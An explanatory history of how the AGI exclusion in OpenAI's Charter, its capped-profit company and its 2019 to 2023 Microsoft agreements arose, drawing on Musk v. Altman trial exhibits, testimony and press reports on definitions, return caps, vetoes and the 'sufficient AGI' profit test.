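# The origins of the AGI clause in OpenAI's capped-profit company and its early Microsoft deals

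## The Charter and the capped-profit company, 2018 to March 2019

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work better than people, for everyone's benefit. From 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and licensed its technology, but the licence excluded AGI. The "AGI clause" is that exclusion and the rule on who decides that AGI exists. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void once OpenAI reached AGI. The clause lasted, in changing forms, until April 2026.

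OpenAI laid the groundwork for the AGI clause before Microsoft invested. In April 2018 it published a Charter, a one-page statement of principles that defined AGI. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. Much of what outsiders know about the months in between comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which made internal documents public and reached trial in a California federal court in April 2026.

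### Why a nonprofit wanted investors

OpenAI expected its computing costs, already high, to rise much further. In 2017, while training a program to play the competitive video game Dota 2, its researchers found that a general learning algorithm kept improving as they gave it more computing power, "seemingly without limit", as OpenAI (2025) put it in a court filing. In emails that OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote in June 2017 that engineers had learned to join hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so the smallest cluster with which a laboratory could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he asked for 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600. The equipment would cost up to $12 million, with another $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year, and spending on hardware would then have to rise exponentially. He thought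 the hardware for AGI might ultimately cost less than $10 billion.

The nonprofit's revenue for 2017, mostly gifts and grants, was about $33 million, according to the tax return listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running catalogue of the trial exhibits. Sutskever's upper figure was about 300 times that.

The founders disagreed about how much of the gap donations could close. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of correspondence from the lawsuit, includes a September 2017 note by Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. She wrote that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached were willing to donate but had a "very large appetite" for investing. In the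 same email, he urged that OpenAI try its best to remain a nonprofit.

Talks with Musk about a for-profit company had by then broken down over who would control it, and Musk left the board in February 2018. Altman kept looking for a way to take investment. In March 2018, according to another of Zilis's notes, he was considering raising money from four or five large corporations, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in.

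OpenAI wrote both its filing and its published timeline as a defendant, with an interest in showing that it had no other choice. Emails from the time support its account of computing costs, but they also show that it was in no immediate danger of running out of money. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. It wanted investors to fund research on the scale it foresaw.

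### The Charter of April 2018

In its Charter, dated 9 April 2018, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on what work a system can do, regardless of whether it is conscious or thinks as a person does. The bar is high, since a system that beat every human at chess, translation and programming would still fall short if most economically valuable work lay elsewhere.

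OpenAI settled on this wording late. The draft that Altman sent Musk on 2 April, preserved in *OpenAI Email Archives*, used the phrase "economically-valuable creative work", and Musk replied that the draft sounded fine. Removing "creative" made the definition cover a much wider range of work, including routine and manual jobs. A system that could only write, design and compose might have met the draft definition but not the published one.

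The published definition has stayed the same since at least March 2019, the date of the earliest archived copy that Willison checked. OpenAI and its leaders have been less careful with the wording elsewhere. On the day of the capped-profit announcement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* of "automated systems", where the Charter has "highly autonomous" ones. In its 2025 court filing, OpenAI described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can also outperform them at most economically valuable work, which seems to add a condition. Such small differences could matter a good deal in a contract under which a licence ends when AGI arrives.

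The rest of the Charter sets out commitments under four headings, of which "broadly distributed benefits" bears most directly on what followed. Under it, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses of AI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest, like the one a trustee owes to a beneficiary or a director owes to a company. Humanity cannot go to court to enforce such a duty, so the sentence is better read as a statement of priorities than as a legal right.

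OpenAI also wrote that it expected to need substantial resources, and in the same sentence promised to "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. This is weaker than a promise to have no conflicts. In hindsight, the sentence looks like preparation for outside money, since Altman was already working on a capped investment when OpenAI published it.

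The Charter has no test for AGI and names nobody to decide when AGI exists. Its definition doesn't specify how large a share of work counts as "most", whether to measure that share by jobs, hours or wages, or by how much a system must outperform people. The nearest thing to a trigger is in the section on long-term safety, where OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. That is a forecast of a rival's progress, so it doesn't help anyone recognise AGI once it has been built.

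All of this was acceptable in a statement of aims, but as Willison pointed out, the parties to a contract that depends on AGI have to know when it has been achieved.

### The term sheet of August 2018

On 31 August 2018 Altman emailed Musk a term sheet, a summary of proposed terms, for a new limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners contribute money (or, here, labour) in return for a share of the profits. The term sheet became an exhibit at the 2026 trial. It was apparently four pages long, according to The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* (2026), and Musk admitted on the stand that he had not read all of it.

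A purple box at the top warned investors that they could lose their capital and see no return, and that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". The drafters reasoned that it might be hard to tell "what role money will play" once AGI existed. In a message about the draft, quoted from the trial in The Verge's *Musk insists he wasn’t kneecapping OpenAI*, Altman explained that the drafters wanted all investors to be clear that "they should never expect a profit".

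The terms under the box, as The Verge reported them, gave the warning some legal force. OpenAI's duty to its principles and mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and the partnership had no obligation to make one. It could put all its cash flow back into research without owing the limited partners anything. The fiduciary duties of the nonprofit's directors were to "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". An investor who thought the directors had sacrificed returns to the mission would have had little ground for complaint, since the investor had agreed that they could.

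Zilis forwarded the email to Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money. Birchall called the proposal a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to argue that investors were not very focused on their return. He had a point about their motives, since donors do not negotiate a return multiple. But the terms on directors' duties and reinvestment were very unusual, and they governed what investors could demand, regardless of their motives.

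Altman also wrote in his covering email that he was inclined to take no equity, to be "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want some if it began to look as though OpenAI would not build AGI but would build something else of value.

The term sheet was a proposal, and the signed agreement may differ from it, but there is good reason to think the main ideas survived. OpenAI formed the partnership in Delaware on 19 September 2018, less than three weeks after Altman's email. When it announced the company six months later, it published an image of the purple box, which by then appeared at the top of its paperwork for investors and employees.

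### OpenAI LP

Brockman and Sutskever announced the capped-profit company in a post on 11 March (OpenAI, 2019). They wrote that OpenAI would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people, and that no existing legal structure they knew of struck the right balance between raising money and serving the mission. According to a blunter draft that Altman had sent Musk five days earlier, OpenAI had been unable to raise that much money as a nonprofit and had feared that becoming an ordinary for-profit company would mean giving up the mission.

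The solution was OpenAI LP, which OpenAI called a "capped-profit" company. Most of the staff, around 100 people, moved to it. The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., became the general partner, and its board controlled the new company. Investors and employees were the limited partners, and each signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. That obligation included the Charter's promise to assist a rival project, and OpenAI warned that keeping the promise could reduce or eliminate payouts to investors.

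Two rules dealt with conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, which expressly included any decision to make payouts to investors and employees.

The board had eight members in March 2019. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman were employees of OpenAI LP, and the other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Zilis. A minority of eight is at most three, so even if all three employees had held stakes, the other five would have decided on payouts. OpenAI did not list each director's holdings in the post. It also did not specify whether a foundation's investment counted as a stake for the director behind it, which left Hoffman's position unclear because his charitable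 foundation was among the first investors.

Altman described a more drastic power in an October 2022 draft of a message to Musk, which OpenAI published in its timeline. He wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". The 2019 post has no such sentence, but the agreement that everyone signed refers to losing "all" of a stake, which suggests a similar power.

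### How the cap worked

OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each limited partner in advance. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds, when the risk would be smaller. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

Suppose an investor in the first round put in $10 million. The investor could receive at most 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits would otherwise have come to $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. If the share came to $30 million, a threefold return, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would receive nothing from the cap.

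The cap would therefore limit investors' returns only if OpenAI LP was extraordinarily successful. Otherwise, they would be in much the same position as investors in another start-up. Brockman and Sutskever justified the cap by saying that if OpenAI succeeded, they expected it to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, and most of that value would go to the nonprofit.

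The first-round investors included Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation. Microsoft was not among them. It invested $1 billion later in 2019, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps, so the first-round cap of 100 times isn't evidence of Microsoft's terms.

Critics doubted that the arrangement would hold. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop OpenAI, which had already restructured once, from moving further towards profit. Other questions were whether the cap could rise from 100 times to 1,000 times, and whether the minority of directors with stakes might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. The announcement offered limited reassurance, because OpenAI pledged to keep only the mission fixed and wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The worry about the cap was justified, since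 the 2025 restructuring turned the business into a company that can earn unlimited returns for its investors, as *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reported, although a nonprofit still oversees it.

### AGI in the two documents

Neither the March 2019 post nor the term sheet provisions that The Verge reported set AGI apart from OpenAI's other technology by excluding it from what investors would share in or what OpenAI might sell. The reported provisions mention AGI only in the warning about money. In the post, AGI is the goal of the whole enterprise, and OpenAI hoped to work out how to produce a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

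Under that plan, the profits would come from AGI. A year earlier, Zilis had similarly described a capped return payable if OpenAI got to "some semblance of money-making AGI". The cap limited how much investors could receive, whatever technology earned it, whereas excluding AGI from a licence limits which technology a partner may use, regardless of the money involved. OpenAI had no evident need for such an exclusion in March 2019, when it was concentrating on research and had no commercial products.

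The post also did not say who would decide that AGI had arrived. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions that set investors' interests against the mission. A decision about AGI could easily have fallen under that rule, but this is an inference, since the only example OpenAI gave was payouts. The earliest wording Willison found that separates "pre-AGI technologies" from AGI dates from 22 July 2019, the day OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment.

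## The first Microsoft agreements, 2019 to 2021

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option for a second billion. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to its technology. This account comes from GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit a few months before the trial. The AGI clause began in this licence.

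### The July 2019 announcement

OpenAI (2019) announced the deal on 22 July in a post by Brockman, who presented licensing as an alternative to building a product. OpenAI needed a lot of capital for computing power, and Brockman wrote that a product was the most obvious way to cover the cost but would mean changing focus. OpenAI instead intended to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them.

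Only the prefix "pre-" in the post indicated that AGI was excluded from Microsoft's licence, and OpenAI did not say who would decide when the "pre-AGI" period had ended. OpenAI wrote that the two companies would develop a computing platform within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, "which will scale to AGI". Microsoft would therefore own the machines on which OpenAI hoped to build AGI, but would have no licence to AGI itself.

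Brockman also described AGI, more loosely than the Charter does, as a system that could master a field of study "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. The Charter defines AGI by its performance at economically valuable work, so a system could meet either description without meeting the other. One with a world-class command of a dozen sciences would fit Brockman's description, but most paid work isn't a field of study, and the same system might be no use in a warehouse or on a hospital ward. Another might do most jobs somewhat better than the people who hold them without reaching the top of any academic field. The Charter's definition also includes autonomy, whereas Brockman's AGI is a tool that works with people.

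In its press release, Microsoft (2019) wrote of AGI helping people solve "currently intractable multidisciplinary problems" such as climate change. This describes AGI's purpose but would not help anyone recognise an AGI.

Brockman went further in emailed answers to *Fortune*. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reports that he saw no contradiction between the deal and OpenAI's founding philosophy, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said licensing was meant to fund the work on AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse to license even a pre-AGI technology if doing so went against the mission.

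A separate exclusion for AGI would have been useful even if OpenAI could refuse any licence. A laboratory that relies on one company for both money and computers may find it hard to refuse that company anything, and a term agreed in advance would avoid a dispute later. OpenAI's discretion may also have been narrower in the contract than Brockman suggested, because he was answering a reporter and not quoting the contract.

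### The contract

The 2019 agreement, which is 36 pages long, became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in the Musk trial. According to Field's short note for The Verge, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The parties used the Charter's wording rather than Brockman's Curie, Turing and Bach, changing only "systems" to "a system".

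The change from plural to singular may only reflect a drafter's habit, but read strictly, it sets a stricter test for AGI. A collection of specialised programs for accounts, driving and legal research might together outperform people at most valuable work. The Charter's plural wording could count such a collection as AGI, while the contract would require a single system to do all of that work. That reading favours Microsoft, because its licence could still cover anything short of AGI.

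The vague word "most" also came from the Charter, and Field quotes no number or test that would define it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relayed a profit threshold of about $100 billion from The Information, but that threshold reportedly dates from a later agreement.

Field's note covers only the contract's length and its definition. Outsiders depend on later accounts for how the licence excluded AGI, and the best is the sworn testimony of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in May 2026. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported him as saying that under the initial agreements Microsoft got no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI. The 2025 restructuring added those rights. The report paraphrases Nadella, and "initial agreements" could cover more than the 2019 contract. It is still credible because it fits the 2019 announcement and the testimony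 was useful to both sides in court. Microsoft could point to how limited its early rights were, while Musk's lawyers wanted to show how far those rights had grown.

It is less clear what Microsoft would have kept once OpenAI built AGI. If the contract only left AGI out of the licence, Microsoft could have gone on selling products based on earlier models and would have missed only the new system and whatever followed it. If AGI ended the licence altogether, Microsoft would also have lost the earlier models, on which its own products were built. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" and the report of Nadella's testimony both suggest that Microsoft would have kept the earlier models. Willison seems to mean that it would have lost them, since he describes its commercial rights as becoming void.

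Microsoft would probably have kept its investment in either case. It had a stake in OpenAI LP as well as a licence, and OpenAI expected investors' capped returns to come from AGI. Microsoft could therefore profit from AGI, up to a limit, without any right to use it.

The other was knowledge of how OpenAI built its models. Nadella testified that over the deals of 2019, 2021 and 2023 Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" and the right to place 20 of its full-time employees at OpenAI, though the report of his testimony doesn't tie either to a particular year. Even if a contract kept a finished AGI from Microsoft, its engineers could still know how OpenAI had built the model before it.

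Fortune (2025) reported that before the 2025 restructuring "OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had been reached". The article does not say whether OpenAI already had that power in 2019, and OpenAI's published statement that its board decides dates from 2023. If the 2019 contract did not say who would decide, a disagreement over whether a system met the definition would have been an ordinary contract dispute, which a judge or arbitrator would have settled by interpreting "most economically valuable work".

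### Why Microsoft signed

Microsoft had been unenthusiastic about OpenAI not long before. In 2016 it had agreed to supply $50 million worth of computing over three years, partly to win a well-known customer from Amazon. When OpenAI asked in 2017 for 10,000 servers for its Dota 2 project, the Microsoft executive Jason Zander told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google. These exchanges are in the court documents that GeekWire reviewed. The record is partial because Musk's side had picked the latest batch to support its case.

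The tone had worsened by January 2018, when Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the graphics processors used to train AI. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited the laboratory a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. But Scott thought OpenAI was building credibility very fast, and he worried that it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff".

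Concern about Google changed his mind, or at least gave him a reason to act. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had looked into the gaps between Google's and Microsoft's ability to train models and "got very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this".

Gates opposed the investment. According to Nadella's deposition, Gates was clear about "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should develop AI in-house instead of betting so heavily on another company. Nadella and Scott overrode that advice because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models, programs that learn to predict and produce text, was more promising than the other approaches of the time. Nadella gave this account after ChatGPT's release, when the judgement had plainly proved right,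 but Scott's email was written at the time and supports the part of the account about Google.

On 14 July, eight days before the announcement, Hood wrote that the cap on returns was "actually larger than 90% of public companies", so she was not sure that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was, but Hood's remark gives some indication of its size. A cap that high would limit Microsoft's returns only if the investment became one of the most profitable ever made. Hood also expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing on Azure than from any capped return. Kahn pointed out that some of the $1 billion was likely to come back to Microsoft as payment for Azure.

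None of these reasons depended on owning AGI. Scott wanted to catch up with Google in training models and Hood was counting on cloud revenue, both of which were possible with pre-AGI technology. Microsoft's head of AI research had seen little sign that AGI was near. In 2019, Microsoft probably saw the exclusion as a small concession about an event its executives did not need to plan for.

The AGI clause would look like a bigger concession as Microsoft came to rely on OpenAI, because the company would have much more to lose if its licence stopped at AGI. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had left much of the development of its core technology to OpenAI and had come to depend on it heavily, though he was speaking mostly of the later and larger investment.

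### The veto over Major Decisions

Microsoft also gained a veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. In an internal memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, OpenAI listed the "Major Decisions" that would need Microsoft's approval. They included restructuring, merging or dissolving the company, and paying out money to the partners. These decisions needed a majority vote of the limited partners, weighted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft's share of the contributions was 85%, so none of them could pass without its approval.

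If that 85% reflects the full $1 billion, everyone else had put in about $176 million between them.

Brockman had told Kahn that Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake. The two statements are compatible because votes were weighted by capital contributed, not by ownership. Employees received their interests in the partnership for their work. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) describes deposition evidence that the nonprofit received its interest in exchange for assets. Microsoft could therefore own less than half of the company and still cast nearly all the votes that counted on a Major Decision.

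Microsoft could block a merger but could not order one, and the nonprofit's board still ran the company. Microsoft had a right to a seat on that board but, Kahn reported, had not used it. Under the safeguard of March 2019, only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts, but the new right meant that Microsoft, the investor with the most money at stake, also had to approve them.

Microsoft's veto probably did not cover a finding that AGI had arrived. The memo's list, as GeekWire gives it, does not mention AGI. Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's testimony describes a broader right to take part in major decisions "that affected its commercialization of the technology", and such a finding would certainly have affected that. But the memo is probably the better guide because it was written at the time, and a veto over the finding would be hard to reconcile with Fortune's report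 that OpenAI alone could decide. The veto is known to have mattered in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft could bargain over its AGI terms in the same negotiation.

### The GPT-3 licence, September 2020

In September 2020, fourteen months after the announcement, Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had introduced earlier that year. This was the first prominent use of the licensing arrangement. Musk wrote on Twitter that the move seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

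Altman texted him in October to explain. According to The Verge's summary of the exhibit, OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products but remained free to release its work itself. OpenAI would keep selling access through an API, a service that lets customers send text to a model and get an answer without having a copy of the model. The licence's exclusivity therefore applied to other companies seeking a copy, not to OpenAI. Nadella described the arrangement the same way at the trial.

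Altman justified the decision by writing that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", referring to Google's AI laboratory, and that Microsoft still looked like the source of money that required the least compromise. Musk answered that it was a mistake to be hypocritical, or to appear so, and that OpenAI should at least change its name. According to notes of a meeting that October, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella told them to give Musk's view some thought.

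Brockman's 2019 assurance had formally held, since OpenAI had chosen to license GPT-3. But the licence was more generous than his words had led people to expect, because it made Microsoft an exclusive licensee rather than just a "preferred partner". It seems to have changed nothing about AGI. GPT-3 was pre-AGI technology by any definition in circulation, whereas Musk would later claim in court that GPT-4 was AGI.

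### The investment of March 2021

In late October 2020, Altman asked Musk for advice on another Microsoft investment, and by February 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating it. Altman told Microsoft's team in an email that GeekWire quotes that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". He also said he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", though less than three years earlier he had wanted investors to understand that they should never expect a profit.

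The companies closed the deal in March 2021, for up to $2 billion. It is not public how far Altman moved from the term sheet, or on which points. His email was about making Microsoft commercially successful. It gives no reason to think that he made concessions on AGI, and Nadella's testimony suggests that he did not. If Microsoft first gained rights to post-AGI technology in 2025, neither the GPT-3 licence nor the 2021 investment had granted them. The parties could still have reworded the definition of AGI or the procedure for deciding that it existed without contradicting Nadella's testimony.

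Microsoft did not disclose its 2021 investment in OpenAI until January 2023, when it announced a much larger one.

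## The 2023 investment and the statement that the board decides

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft committed another $10 billion, bringing its total to about $13 billion. Much of the new commitment was cloud computing instead of cash, as Goldman reported in *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?* (2024). By November, OpenAI had published the rule that its nonprofit's board decides when AGI exists. Outsiders know the 2023 terms from trial testimony, press reports about documents and OpenAI's own statements, and these sources don't fully agree.

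### What Microsoft gained

While questioning Nadella in May 2026, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft wider access to OpenAI's technology, exclusive rights to commercialise it, and the right to place 20 engineers at OpenAI during the first three years. Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Molo also said Microsoft's access now included AGI, which contradicts what OpenAI told the public in 2023.

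Microsoft argued that Musk had sued too late, because he knew or should have known of his claim before 14 November 2021. Musk's side therefore had to show that the 2023 deal was different in kind from those of 2019 and 2021. In his closing argument, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo told the jury that Musk had accepted the first two deals partly because they capped Microsoft's return, and that the third differed in its size and in the rights it granted. The point about the cap is weak, since the 2023 deal also had one.

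Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, a November 2023 analysis for business readers, gave a more neutral account. It described Microsoft's licence as perpetual and covering all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI, including source code and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

According to a footnote in the same article, the original agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own with OpenAI's technology, a restriction that OpenAI had not mentioned in its 2019 announcement. Without that bar, Microsoft could have used the code and weights of a strong OpenAI model to keep developing it. If Microsoft had reached AGI that way, the licence's exclusion of OpenAI's AGI might not have applied, because the result would not have been OpenAI's system. The author understood that the latest agreement had removed the bar, but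 the footnote cites no document. If the author was right, Microsoft gained a route to AGI in 2023 that did not depend on OpenAI's board.

### The "Our structure" page

OpenAI set out its governance on a web page titled *Our structure*. It rewrote the page after its October 2025 restructuring, and the current version has no rule about AGI. The fullest contemporary quotation of the earlier version is in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*, published in November 2023, a few days after the board dismissed Altman.

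OpenAI wrote that the board "determines when we've attained AGI". It repeated the Charter's definition of AGI but used the singular, "a highly autonomous system", as the 2019 contract does. It added that "such a system" fell outside Microsoft's licences to its intellectual property and outside their "other commercial terms", all of which covered only technology that came before AGI.

The policy predated the crisis that drew attention to it. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The page may date from about July, when, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, OpenAI first posted its directors' names on its website. OpenAI was still using the wording a year later, when Fortune (2024) quoted it.

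Unlike the 2019 announcement, the page named the board as the body that would decide when AGI had been reached, and it excluded AGI from Microsoft's "other commercial terms" as well as its licence. OpenAI gave no procedure for the decision. The passage CryptoSlate quoted does not cover what evidence the directors would need or whether Microsoft could challenge their finding. The page was also not a contract, and although Musk described the licence itself as giving the board this task in his 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon republished, his lawyers may have taken that from the page.

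### What Microsoft would have lost

Many writers have described the consequences of AGI as more drastic than this. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* says that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms "will end when the board says AGI has appeared". heise online's *General artificial intelligence* cites a New York Times report, based on 19 anonymous sources, that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technologies. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* says that a declaration of AGI might let OpenAI leave the contract or give it leverage in renegotiating.

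The published wording supports the view that Microsoft would lose rights only to the AGI itself. OpenAI excluded "such a system", meaning the AGI, and wrote that the licences apply to pre-AGI technology. Finding that a new system is AGI would not make GPT-4 AGI, so Microsoft could have kept using GPT-4. Goldman read the passage this way in 2024. Stratechery described a perpetual licence to everything short of AGI, which would have the same effect.

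Some reports fall in between. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*, a brief of a June 2025 press story, reports that OpenAI could limit Microsoft's access to its *future* technology. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, which summarises reporting by the technology news site The Information, states that OpenAI could end "certain Microsoft agreements". Microsoft's exclusive rights were probably among the things at risk. Microsoft (2025) wrote that its new terms preserved its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property "until Artificial General Intelligence". If the new terms did preserve the earlier arrangement, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity at AGI under the earlier terms too, even if it could keep its copy of GPT-4.

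Even the smaller loss would have been serious. If OpenAI had declared a new system to be AGI and begun to sell it, customers would have moved to it, leaving Microsoft with a permanent right to models that fewer and fewer people wanted. Microsoft was also collecting about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. If that arrangement was one of the "other commercial terms", Microsoft would have received nothing from sales of the new system.

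### The rule among the other safeguards

Altman mentioned the AGI rule to the Senate alongside five numbered safeguards. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring plans, reproduced the list. Most of the safeguards restated the 2019 arrangements: the nonprofit's control of the for-profit subsidiary, the priority of the mission and the caps on profits. Altman also testified that a majority of the directors were independent, and that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

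By 2023 OpenAI's control structure had more layers than in 2019. The nonprofit owned a company that managed the for-profit business, now called OpenAI Global, LLC, and Microsoft held a minority economic interest in that business. The LLC's operating agreement, which Stratechery quoted, kept the main ideas of Altman's 2018 term sheet, including the warning that the company "may never make a profit".

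The caps and the AGI rule covered different dangers. With only a cap, Microsoft might have run an AGI in its own products indefinitely, as long as its share of the profits stopped at the agreed total. The caps limited what investors could earn from everything OpenAI built before AGI, which the AGI rule did not cover. Hedley and colleagues took the AGI rule to mean that the nonprofit would control the technology and could offer subsidised access to it or even hand it to a government.

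The directors' independence mattered because a finding of AGI would have cost somebody money. A director with equity might lose money if Microsoft withdrew its support, or gain if OpenAI could sell the new system on better terms. Directors without equity had no such stake, but their duty to the mission did not determine how they should interpret the definition. A director who thought it dangerous for Microsoft to control powerful systems had a reason to declare AGI early, while one who feared losing the computers the research depended on had a reason to declare it late. Both could sincerely have believed they were serving humanity. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, suggested that OpenAI's unusual structure and mission statements may already have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they dismissed Altman.

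### Sufficient AGI

In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, that the 2023 agreement also had a financial test, now known as "sufficient AGI". Under the wording Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total amount that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. That maximum was about $100 billion.

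The word "ability" matters because the test concerns what a system could earn, a point several summaries missed. heise online wrote that a model would count as AGI once it generated at least $100 billion in profit. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed the figure meant annual profits and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever", because OpenAI had never made a profit. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could be many years away.

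That conclusion doesn't follow from the wording Willison quotes. The sum was a total, not an annual figure, and OpenAI would not have had to earn it first. A system plainly able to run a large part of the economy might have qualified at once, even if OpenAI was losing money when it finished building it.

A test of ability also has problems, because someone has to forecast the profits. The forecast depends on prices, competitors, the cost of computing and, above all, the period it covers, which the quoted passage doesn't specify. A product that made $2 billion a year in profit would reach $100 billion in fifty years, but nobody would call it AGI for that reason.

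It also matters whether the profit test replaced the Charter's definition or was added to it. Slashdot's summary says the companies defined AGI by profit, but also that the contract used the Charter's wording. The Decoder describes the profit requirement as an addition to that wording. An addition makes more sense, since a very popular chatbot might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work. If both tests applied, that chatbot would not be AGI, and neither would a system that could do most work but cost too much to run to ever make that profit.

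### The $92 billion target

Much of the $100 billion probably came from Microsoft's target return on its OpenAI investment. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the company's board a memo, later shown at the trial, with the financial terms of the investment. They gave Microsoft a target redemption amount of $92 billion on its cumulative $13 billion, about seven times its money and far below the first-round cap of 100 times.

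Under the terms, the $92 billion was closer to a ceiling on Microsoft's return, though GeekWire described it as a projected return and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) as a goal. Once OpenAI had paid every investor its target amount, the remaining profits belonged to the nonprofit. Nothing guaranteed that Microsoft would reach the ceiling, and Nadella told Molo to write "92" or "zero" or "negative".

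The target would also grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of adjustments for inflation, until OpenAI had met it. Leaving inflation aside, it would go from $92 billion to $110.4 billion after one increase, $132.5 billion after two, $159 billion after three and $190.8 billion after four. The first increase alone would be $18.4 billion, more than Microsoft had invested in total.

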